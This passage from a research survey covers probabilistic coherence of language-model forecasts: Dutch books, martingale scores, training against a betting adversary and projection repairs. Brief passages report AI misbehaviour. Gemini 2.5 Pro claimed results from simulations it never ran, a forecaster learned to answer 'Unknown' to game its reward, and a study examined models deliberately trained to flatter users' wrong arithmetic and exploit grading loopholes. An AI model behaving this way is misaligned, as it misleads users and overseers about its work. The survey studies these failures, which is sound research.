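Other critics worry that similar reasoning would also justify implausible principles. Bas van Fraassen used similar bets to defend a principle called Reflection, which requires a person to have 90% credence in P on the supposition that she will later have 90% credence in P. This is implausible if she expects someone to mislead her in the meantime. Rescorla replies that the two arguments differ in when the bettor places her last bet. In van Fraassen's argument, she places it only if the person's credence reaches a certain number, so she can lose money by misjudging that credence. In Lewis's, she places it only if Q turns out to be true. Rescorla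 concludes that the argument for Reflection fails and leaves open whether Lewis's succeeds.

Miller rejects Christensen's distinction between disagreeing with oneself at a single time and disagreeing with oneself across two times. He compares all such conflicts to a computer network in which a faulty processor sends different values to different parts of it. Since the same kind of uncorrected error can cause any of these conflicts, he sees no principled reason to treat only ordinary Dutch books as a fault in an agent.

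Forgetting does little to justify inconsistent bets by a language model, because the same fixed network produces the answers before and after the new evidence, and the researcher has only added a sentence to the prompt. Christensen's couple is a closer comparison if each conversation counts as a separate agent, as in one of the replies Goldstein considers.

### Updates that nobody can predict

Lewis's test requires the forecaster's conditional credences, but a weaker test requires only its credences before and after the news. The weaker test relies on the martingale property, under which the average of the credences a forecaster might move to should equal its present credence. For example, a forecaster that expects its credence to be 80% tomorrow already has reason to hold that credence today.

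The "expected evidence" rule guarantees that anyone who plans to conditionalize has this property according to her own credences. If she gives Q a 50% chance, and gives P a 60% chance if Q is true and 20% if it is false, her credence in P must now be 40%, the average of the two credences she may move to. The property is weaker than conditionalization because a forecaster that updated in the wrong direction, moving to 20% on learning Q and 60% on learning that Q is false, would also have it. Lewis's bettor could guarantee a 20-cent profit against that forecaster.

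A forecaster that lacks the property may lose money only on average. Suppose forecasts of 70% rise to 75% on average, with half going to 90% and half to 60%. A bettor who buys at 70 cents and sells after the change makes 20 cents on half the questions and loses 10 cents on the rest. She earns an average of 5 cents per question, but she isn't guaranteed a profit on any single one.

Catonini and Lanzani prove that a forecaster who applies Bayes' rule with a mistaken idea of how the evidence arises can avoid a sure loss but still lose on average, whatever the truth is. For example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being ill and believes that a test is 90% accurate, when it is really 70% accurate. After a positive result, her credence that the patient is ill is 90%, so a bettor sells her a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the patient is ill. After a negative result, her credence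 is 10%, so the bettor buys the same kind of ticket from her for 10 cents. The bettor gains 90 cents when the test is wrong and loses 10 cents when it is right, for an average gain of 0.3 × 90 − 0.7 × 10 = 20 cents, whether or not the patient is ill.

The doctor's overreaction also makes her updates predictable. In a group of patients where 80% are ill, she will start at 80% and end at 72% on average. If she made the opposite mistake and treated a 90% accurate test as 70% accurate, her average would rise to 83%. High credences that tend to fall are therefore a sign of overreaction, and high credences that tend to rise are a sign that the forecaster gives evidence too little weight.

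### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this idea to test how language models reason. They fitted the line

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

to a model's beliefs on many questions. The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero if nobody can predict the changes from the starting beliefs. With M = 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% will on average change by five percentage points more than one that starts at 30%. He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment.

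The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three tasks. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions posted on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some prompts told the model to consider that it might be wrong, and others told it to argue only for its existing belief.

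When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt, and significantly so in 48. The table averages the scores over the six models. Each score measures one step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning.

| Task | No instruction | Told to doubt itself | Told to defend its belief | Debate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
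| Forecasting | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Paper review | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Telling a model to doubt itself made little difference except in forecasting. Telling it to defend its belief doubled the forecasting score, as one would expect. But this prompt also produced all three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning, which were on paper review. He et al. report an average of 0.086 for step-by-step reasoning on that task, but this ignores the minus signs, and the average with them is 0.057. They also conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, although scores on paper review were higher with debate. DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched model.

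He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and write down a probability after every step, rather than asking the models themselves for probabilities. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of other models and two people, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. But the instructions asked GPT-4o for its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how the reasoning sways a reader. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once. If later steps influenced its early ratings, those ratings would already be shifted in the direction of the coming change, and the score would be positive even for a perfect reasoner.

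A positive score can also be a sign of good reasoning. Suppose a model's initial estimate is 60% for events that happen 80% of the time. If reasoning moves the estimate to 80%, the change is predictable but correct. The models in these experiments received no new evidence as they reasoned, so any improvement had to come from making better use of the information they already had.

The forecasting results count against this innocent explanation, because setups with higher Martingale Scores had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero went with a slightly better Brier score than always answering 50% would get, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a slightly worse one. The association remained when He and colleagues controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt, but it doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors. They also acknowledge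 that they didn't demonstrate the same link on paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are erratic.

### Overreaction in newer models

Later models have instead overreacted when given real data. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and gave them the results after each batch. A smaller model read the five models' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought it was that each ingredient belonged in the best recipe. The Martingale Scores were negative, which indicates overreaction, and beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones.

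Akke and colleagues also found that random errors by the judge push the original score below zero, because a reading that is too high is usually followed by a lower one. For a simulated perfect reasoner with noisy readings, the original method gave −0.035. Their corrected method, which uses the reading from one step earlier to filter out the error, gave 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The five models' scores were still negative after this correction, which assumes that the judge's errors at different steps are unrelated. Noise of this kind can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, because it lowers scores.

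A second test gave the same result. If a forecaster assigns a statement probability p, its uncertainty can be measured as p(1 − p). A rational forecaster's squared changes in belief add up, on average, to the uncertainty it loses. Going from 50% to 100% removes 0.25 of uncertainty. A forecaster that goes from 50% to 90%, then to 20%, then to 100% has squared changes of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.64, which total 1.29. A rational forecaster can occasionally move this much, but the models' beliefs moved too much on average.

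The two sets of results are compatible. A model may hold more firmly to its view when it has only its own arguments to consider, and still overreact to new data. The experiments also used models from different generations, and nobody has yet run both experiments on the same models.

When a prompt supplies all the relevant probabilities, recent models can update almost perfectly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* invented classes of proteins and gave models the starting probability of each class and the probability of each experimental result for each class. Without written reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, they came close to the exact answers. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run,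 but it matched the ideal reasoner once it could run code.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a measure for cases where the researcher doesn't know the right probabilities. It uses the probabilities the model itself gives the evidence under each hypothesis to calculate how far the model's beliefs should move, then correlates those changes with the actual ones. A model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect correlation, but Lewis's bettor could still exploit it.

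*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the martingale property without any new evidence. Small open models answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. They could see only their own earlier answers, so the probabilities for the tenth answer, averaged over many runs, should have matched those for the first. In an example with Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities drifted for about five answers, then settled. Starting the list with answers sampled in separate conversations reduced the drift, as did training the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones. But less drift didn't always bring better calibration. On one set of common-sense questions, starting with five sampled answers raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 78%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 13 to 20 percentage points.

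Unpredictable updates don't show that reasoning helps, either. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, consider a perfect forecast of whether a model's final answer will be right. The forecast already accounts for the expected effect of the remaining reasoning, so its changes are unpredictable whether that reasoning helps or harms. For example, two attempts at a problem could each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, while the answer the model would give if stopped now is 75% likely to be right in the first attempt and 25% in the second. The model should stop in the first and continue in the second, but the forecast is 50% in both. In an experiment, Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which a small reasoning model had a correct answer to a maths problem. Letting it continue from those points lowered its accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage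 points, with most of the losses on a few problems.

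## Training a model against a betting adversary

Andrews proposes training a model to reduce the largest profit a bettor can guarantee against its answers. Calculating that profit doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a developer can generate as many questions as she likes. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new questions based on where the first has been inconsistent.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that each reduce a penalty. A count of violations is a poor penalty because a small improvement usually leaves the count unchanged. The bettor's profit works better because it changes gradually, and her stakes determine which way each answer should move. Against the 60/60 forecaster, she sells half a ticket on each candidate and makes (p₁ + p₂ − 1)/2, or 10 cents. Lowering either price by a cent reduces her profit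 by half a cent, so training pushes both prices down.

The bettor's profit is zero whether the model splits the probability between the two candidates 50/50, 90/10 or 10/90, so this penalty does not train the model to favour the stronger candidate. Andrews therefore recommends the penalty for measurement and as an addition to other training signals, "not a standalone objective".

### A first measurement that should have ended the project

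Dragonevskiy tried such a penalty on small open models. Before each main experiment, he wrote down in his own dated files which results would count as success. He also decided to start only if at least one of the models he measured had a median exploitability of 0.05 or more. Otherwise, he would conclude that models were already coherent enough and close the project.

Dragonevskiy wrote 600 groups of statements, some about real capitals, mountains, rivers and people's ages, and others about invented things. Within a group, one statement might negate another, paraphrase it, or follow from two others. The models answered in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and numbered options in Russian. He took each probability from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible first words of its answer.

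| Model | Median exploitability within a format | Mean profit across two formats | Statements with a profit above 0.25 across formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

All four medians were below 0.05. Dragonevskiy accepted this result for questions within one format. He then looked for profits elsewhere in the same data and found them between the Russian yes-or-no format and the English true-or-false one. A profit above 0.25 per dollar staked means that the two probabilities for one statement differed by more than 50 percentage points. His two-author argument predicts such gaps, but he acknowledges that finding a pattern afterwards doesn't test the theory. The two formats also differ in language, so some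 of the gap may come from a small model's weaker Russian.

Large profits across formats can also come from the researcher's mistakes. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true", so his program misread answers as their opposites. He noticed only because the formats disagreed so badly, and he discarded the run. Answers in the numbered format barely correlated with those in the other two, so he left that format out of the comparison.

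### Half the runs collapse

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest Qwen model. In the control runs, he penalized it only for wrong answers to factual questions. In the other runs, he added a penalty equal to the profit of a bettor limited to two statements at a time. She could bet on a statement and its negation, for a profit of |p + p′ − 1|/2, or on the same statement in two formats, for a profit of |p − p′|/2. He did four runs of each kind, with different random seeds.

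| | Before training | Task loss only | Task loss plus bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability on negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72% | 95% | 70% |

The bettor's profit on negations almost disappeared, even on statements the model hadn't trained on. But two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave every statement a probability of 50%. In the other, its answers were extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. The bettor can't profit from a model that gives "Paris is the capital of France" 50% and its negation 50%, or from one that gives them 0% and 100%.

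Exploitability did not reveal this problem. The run that Dragonevskiy describes as healthy was right on 86% of facts and 98% of chains, and its exploitability on negations was 0.006. The other three runs averaged about 0.002, so choosing the run with the lowest exploitability would have rejected the healthy one.

In the control runs, training on facts alone raised accuracy by 31 percentage points but made the model more exploitable on negations. A small model can evidently learn that a statement is true without learning to call its negation false.

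### Adding known answers

To prevent collapse, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on the statements the bettor traded, wherever he knew whether they were true. The whole penalty was now

task loss + 0.3 × bettor's profit + 0.5 × (p − t)²,

where t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Statements about invented things had no target, since about 50% is the honest answer to them.

This time he did ten runs, and eight avoided collapse, exactly the number he had required in advance. Accuracy on new facts averaged 85%, compared with 83% for ten control runs. Exploitability also fell on a kind of inconsistency the bettor had never traded on, in which a model rates it likely that A is larger than B and that B is larger than C, but unlikely that A is larger than C. Average exploitability on these sets of claims fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020.

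The Brier penalty may not account for all of the extra stability, because Dragonevskiy made two other changes at the same time. He cut the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3, and he saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. Four runs with the weight back at 1 still averaged 95% on chains of comparisons, so the lower weight was probably not essential. But those runs also kept the best saved version, and the selection rule counted accuracy on known facts, so it could have picked versions saved before a run began to collapse.

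Dragonevskiy later ran the same training without the bettor, to separate her effect from that of the Brier penalty.

| Training | Exploitability on negations (median) | Profit across formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task loss and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Task loss, Brier penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty alone more than halved exploitability on negations, which makes sense because the targets for a statement and its negation always add up to 1. The penalty didn't reduce the profit across formats, so that improvement came from training against the bettor.

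The need for known answers makes Andrews's proposal somewhat less appealing. A developer doesn't need them for every statement, because the bettor can also trade on statements without them, but she needs enough to keep the model's answers tied to the truth.

The figures for negations also look better than they should because they are medians. When Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment on another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, median exploitability on negations fell from 0.086 to almost zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. A bettor can make at most 0.5 per dollar on a negation, so the mean would be about 0.076 if 15% of statements were at that maximum and the rest were at zero. Training seems to have fixed most pairs but left a minority badly inconsistent. Qwen may have a similar minority that the medians don't show.

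Phi did more than memorise one phrase. It had trained on negations that began with the Russian for "it is not the case that". When the negations began with "it is false that" instead, its median exploitability was 0.005, higher than with the familiar wording but far below the 0.126 of the control runs.

### A bettor that has to find the bets

In these experiments, a formula could calculate the bettor's best stakes because Dragonevskiy had written the statements and knew how they were related. In ordinary text, she would first have to find the statements that contradict each other. As a step towards this, he replaced the formula with a small neural network and trained it to maximise the bettor's guaranteed profit, while training the language model to reduce that profit.

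The network divided one dollar among eight possible bets. Four were genuine, and four were decoys that paired a statement with the negation of an unrelated one. Unrelated statements can be true or false in any combination, so no prices for them allow a guaranteed profit. Dragonevskiy gave the network the prices and a few clues, such as whether the statements shared words or contained a negation, but never labelled the decoys. The network learned to put 75% of its money on genuine bets, up from about 50%. The language model became about as coherent as with the exact formula, but its accuracy on chains of comparisons averaged 74%, down from 91%.

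This is a modest test of a bettor's ability to find contradictions. Someone else prepared the eight candidates, and shared words probably make most decoys easy to spot. But two contradictory claims in a long report may share hardly any words.

### Near-certainty in the larger model

The same settings worked less well on the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Exploitability on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one run in four collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Dragonevskiy then halved the weight on the bettor's profit in two runs and raised the weight on the Brier penalty in two others. All four runs avoided both problems, which suggests that the weights need adjusting for each model, but four runs are too few to show how reliably these changes work.

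He also went back to the first measurement, in which this model had seemed almost perfectly coherent before any training. To see how confident the models had been, he calculated

1 − H(p)/H(0.5),

where H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 for an answer of 50% and 1 for complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. Even its least confident tenth of answers began at between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the kind of question, and a score of 0.70 already corresponds to a probability of about 95% or 5%. The smallest Qwen model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

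A bettor can win either nothing or the maximum from a model that is always certain, because the model's answers either agree completely or contradict each other completely. The results by subject are consistent with this. For the 7-billion-parameter model, median exploitability on negations and paraphrases was zero for capitals and ages, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. These failures are not visible in the overall median, which was 0.0001.

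Dragonevskiy concludes that larger models seem more coherent at least partly because they are more confident. SmolLM3 didn't follow this pattern. It was, correctly, much more confident about real things than invented ones, so the problem may come from how particular companies train their models rather than from model size.

### Training for accuracy instead

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, by Chandak, Goel and colleagues, tests whether a model trained to forecast well also becomes coherent without a bettor. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions, and called the resulting model OpenForecaster. Nothing in its training rewarded being consistent, but they ran Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks before and after.

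| Check | Bettor's profit before | Bettor's profit after | Frequentist score before | Frequentist score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.198 | 0.271 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.131 |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| And–or | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.187 |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.234 | 0.202 |
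| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.227 | 0.222 |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.240 | 0.195 |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.172 | 0.165 |

The bettor's average profit fell by 15% and the frequentist score by 4%. The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, but the detailed results support only the smaller figures. The average profit is still well above the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. Scores improved most, in relative terms, on the "and" and consequence checks, which allow a range of answers. They improved less on the two conditional checks, which had the most consistent link with accuracy among Paleka and colleagues' forecasters.

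The bettor's profit on negation rose by 46%. Dragonevskiy's control runs also became more exploitable on negations as they learned facts, so this may be a common side effect of training for accuracy. Nearly all of OpenForecaster's training questions called for a short answer, such as a name, instead of a yes or no, so the model may have had little practice with "will not".

A reward for accurate probabilities can also encourage empty answers. For the news questions, the model gave one answer and the probability q that it was right. Chandak and colleagues first tried a reward based only on the Brier score, which was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A model that has a 5% chance of being right and reports q = 0.05 can expect a reward of only 0.0025. Answering "Unknown" with q = 0 guarantees a reward of zero. After training on this reward, the model gave that response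 in about 40% of its samples. When the reward included an extra point for every right answer, the share fell to about 4%.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, worry that training can make a model overconfident. If a coin lands heads in a training example and the model trains on that example repeatedly, it learns to say 100%. Moving towards certainty increases its reward, whether or not its reasoning supports this. Lee and colleagues suggest two extra rewards that might help, though they haven't tested either: one from a second model that judges the reasoning, and one for coherent forecasts on related questions, such as whether a presidential candidate will lead the October polls.

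Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs give reason to doubt that coherence alone would help here, because forecasts of 0% and 100% can be coherent. Related questions would be more useful if the developer also scored the model's forecasts on them against the outcomes, as Lee and colleagues suggest might be possible. The outcomes would provide more evidence about what happens, which a bettor can't supply.

### When the score becomes the target

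Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for training models to be consistent. Developers usually score each answer separately, so they miss faults that appear only when they compare answers. For example, a model may change its answer to suit the opinion a user has just expressed. Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than knowing the right answer. They describe three methods: adding a penalty, as Dragonevskiy did; allowing only models that meet a consistency constraint; or training the model towards the nearest set of answers that meets it.

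They warn against training for consistency alone, because a model might avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to say anything useful. Dragonevskiy's runs that ended at 50% everywhere are a clear example. Andrews sees his own penalties as part of the same programme. De Finetti's theorem adds precise constraints on probabilities, but it doesn't rule out uninformative solutions.

Training can also make two inconsistent answers agree in more than one way. *Self-CTRL* (2026), for example, trains models to describe their own behaviour correctly. A model might state a rule that implies refusing a certain request, then comply with the request. Training can remove this inconsistency either by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule, so a developer who cares which one happens needs a standard other than consistency.

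Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simple case mathematically. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its answer matches another of its own samples. If the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer is rewarded more often, so it becomes more common until the right one disappears. The developer can add a term of strength c that pulls the model towards giving all n possible answers equally often. Hwang and Hwang prove that if c is below 1/n, the model almost always settles on the answer it gave most often at the start. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving every answer equally often. With ten possible answers, these thresholds are 0.10 and about 0.28. Between them, the outcome depends on how strongly the model favoured one answer at the start.

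These two outcomes resemble Dragonevskiy's two forms of collapse, although his bettor rewarded a different kind of agreement. A pull that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so it can keep a right answer from disappearing but can't move it above a more popular wrong one.

Such training can still improve a model if the answers it rates most likely are usually right. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* attributes such gains to what the model learned from its original training text. If that is right, the whole process depends on outside information, even if its last stage uses no labels.

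In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models they had deliberately taught to misbehave. Some of the models agreed with users' wrong arithmetic, such as the claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced this habit in only 12% to 42% of runs, and more often made it worse. It usually reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens habits that persist when the wording changes and weakens those that don't. However, much of the improvement also appeared when they trained models on their own answers without selecting for consistency, so consistency itself may explain less of the improvement.

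None of these methods used a bettor's profit, but training on it carries the same risk. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, lower exploitability tended to go with better forecasts, perhaps because careful reasoning improves both. But nobody had trained those models to lower their exploitability. A model trained this way can reach a low score without reasoning any better, so the correlation may no longer hold.

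Keeping some checks out of training helps reveal a model that has learned only a few patterns. It won't reliably reveal a model that has collapsed into, for example, always answering 50%, because that model passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks whether or not it was trained on them. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, accuracy on questions with known answers exposed the collapsed runs.

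## Repairing inconsistent forecasts, and what it does to accuracy

A developer can also correct the model's answers without changing the model. Chadwick and colleagues (2025), whom Andrews and Sarkar cite, are among those who have proposed repairs for models open to Dutch books. The simplest repair is projection, which replaces the stated probabilities with the nearest coherent set. Unlike training against a bettor, projection is guaranteed to reduce the forecasts' total squared error whenever it changes them, whatever the outcome.

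### Why the total error always falls

*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) recounts de Finetti's two definitions of coherence. Forecasts are coherent under the first if no bettor can guarantee a profit against them, and under the second if no rival set of forecasts has a lower total squared error in every possible outcome. De Finetti proved that the two definitions are equivalent. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* gives a more general theorem, published by Predd and colleagues in 2009, that covers a large family of accuracy measures called proper scoring rules. Under these rules, a forecaster expects its best score when it states the probabilities it believes.

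For squared error, the proof uses only the geometry of de Finetti's theorem, in which each possible outcome is a point and coherent forecasts are weighted averages of those points. The total squared error is the squared straight-line distance from the forecasts to the actual outcome's point.

Let p be the stated forecasts, q the nearest coherent forecasts and w the actual outcome. In the triangle joining them, the angle at q is at least 90°. If it were smaller, a short step from q towards w would lead closer to p. The new point would still be coherent, because it is a weighted average of q and w, so q would not have been the nearest. With an angle of at least 90° at q,

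|p − w|² ≥ |p − q|² + |q − w|².

The total error therefore falls by at least |p − q|², the square of the distance the forecasts moved. For the 60/60 forecaster, the nearest coherent forecasts are 50/50, and each pair of forecasts has the same total error whichever candidate wins.

| Forecast | Squared error on the winner | Squared error on the loser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
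| 50/50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The reduction of 0.02 is the square of 0.141, Finger's straight-line distance for this forecaster. That distance is also the profit of a bettor whose squared stakes sum to at most one, so a larger Dutch book means a larger guaranteed improvement.

No other set of forecasts can have a lower squared error than coherent forecasts in every outcome. Coherent forecasts match some probability distribution, and under that distribution they have the lowest possible expected squared error. A set that did better in every outcome would have a lower expected error still, which is impossible.

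### The question the user asked

Suppose a user asked only about candidate A, and the developer added the question about B to check for consistency. The repair lowers the forecast for A from 60% to 50%. If A wins, the squared error on the user's question rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The total error still falls because the error on the added question falls by more.

No repair could guarantee an improvement on the user's question alone. A single forecast between 0% and 100% is always coherent, and changing it makes it worse in one of the two possible outcomes. The repaired answer also depends on which questions the developer adds. If the developer had instead reworded the question about A and received 70%, projection would have raised the user's answer from 60% to 65%, and the guarantee would hold for that pair too.

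Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 50%. The larger margin can't be more likely, so projection sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it worse, but the sum of the squared differences from the true probabilities still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. Projection treats both forecasts as equally trustworthy, so it moves both by the same amount even when only one is wrong.

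The guarantee also covers only squared error, not how often a model's forecasts fall on the right side of 50%. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 45% in one format and 52% in another. Projection sets both to 48.5%, which lowers the total squared error from 0.533 to 0.530 but puts both forecasts on the wrong side of 50% instead of one.

Dragonevskiy found mixed effects of this kind when he projected the answers of a small Qwen model without training it. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that should have received the same probability. The gain on negations makes sense if the model tends to assign probabilities that are too high. For example, if it gives a true statement 90% and its negation 60%, the 60% is on the wrong side of 50%, and projection to 65% and 35% corrects it. The test used only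 206 pairs, so the fall on the other pairs involves at most 13 statements and could be due to chance.

### Forecasts from several models

Projection is most obviously useful when different models answer different parts of a question. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a system that forecast which sector would produce the largest IPO by a US AI startup in 2026. For each of four sectors, it sent a yes-or-no question to a separate specialist model that had no information about the other three. The models' probabilities added up to 250%. The forecasts were 0.749 from the nearest coherent set, so projection was certain to reduce the total squared error on the four questions by at least 0.56.

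If every model had answered all four questions coherently, the system could have averaged their answers, since an average of coherent forecasts is also coherent. But this would have taken four times as many answers, which dividing up the work is meant to avoid.

Kotawala tested projection on 1,876 groups of related questions, split among four models. Projection clearly improved Brier scores on negations, on "and" questions, and on sets of outcomes where exactly one must happen. On "or" questions the gain was only 0.0027, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Kotawala attributes this weaker result to a few questions whose recorded answers broke the assumed logic. For instance, the official answer to "A or B" might be "no" even though A happened, because the combined question had slightly different rules.

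The guarantee no longer holds if the logical constraints are wrong, because the proof assumes that the actual outcome is on the list of possible ones. For example, if a forecaster gives two candidates 45% each and a third 10%, a developer who forgets the third will "repair" the first two forecasts to 50% each. If the third candidate wins, the total squared error on those two forecasts rises from 0.405 to 0.50.

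The benefit of repairing forecasts also depends on how people use them. In a simulation with 1,770 resolved bets, incoherence cost bettors a substantial 0.115 on Kotawala's logarithmic scale when they divided their money in proportion to the forecasts, but only 0.006 when they first made the forecasts coherent themselves.

### Betting the answers against each other

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which repairs inconsistent forecasts using the bettor who trades with a logarithmic market maker. Given a question, it writes related ones, such as the negation, and has an ordinary forecaster answer them all. It then calculates the prices the bettor would move these answers to and returns the price for the original question. If the forecaster gives an event 80% and its negation 40%, ArbitrageForecaster answers 71%, which is the average in log-odds of 80% and the 60% implied by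 the negation.

This repair also comes with a guarantee that, if the bettor is certain to profit, her prices are more accurate than the forecaster's on the group as a whole, whatever happens. This is because her profit is the amount by which her total logarithmic score exceeds the forecaster's. The score measures accuracy by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

The repaired forecaster can still fail the check it uses. Suppose the ordinary forecaster gives a question 50%, a paraphrase 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two and answers about 55% to the question. For the paraphrase, it combines the last two and answers about 65%, although the two answers should be the same. Paleka and colleagues therefore apply the repair to its own output several times. They prove that this removes the inconsistency if the answers settle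 to values strictly between 0% and 100%.

One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. Even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, the paper estimates a cost of about 2 cents per question for one round and $2,500 for four. It therefore tests only a few versions, which use negation, paraphrase, both, or expected evidence. The table gives the bettor's average profit on news questions after four rounds, with the Brier score in the last row.

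| Check | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Both | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
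| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each version did much better on the checks it used. But repairing negations doubled the bettor's profit on the "but" and conditional checks, raised it almost sixfold on the "and" check, and made the forecasts less accurate. Perhaps the model answered the negated questions badly, especially negations of complicated questions, and the repair mixed those worse answers into the originals.

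Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method brings no reliable gain in accuracy or on other checks. This seems right for the method overall but a little harsh on the expected-evidence version, which lowered the average profit on all ten checks and improved the Brier score by 6%. They had predicted that this version would help broadly, because each round adds a new question that bears on the original. But after four rounds an answer draws on 13 forecasts, and averaging many forecasts often improves accuracy by itself. They didn't compare this version with a plain average of repeated answers.

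### A second model that reads the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues made that comparison. They repaired forecasts from the GPT-5.1 forecaster whose inconsistencies they had measured. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about its opposite, its alternatives, and broader and narrower events, forming clusters of about seven questions on average. Another model call checked the logical relations, and the researchers found no mistakes when they reviewed 150 approved groups by hand.

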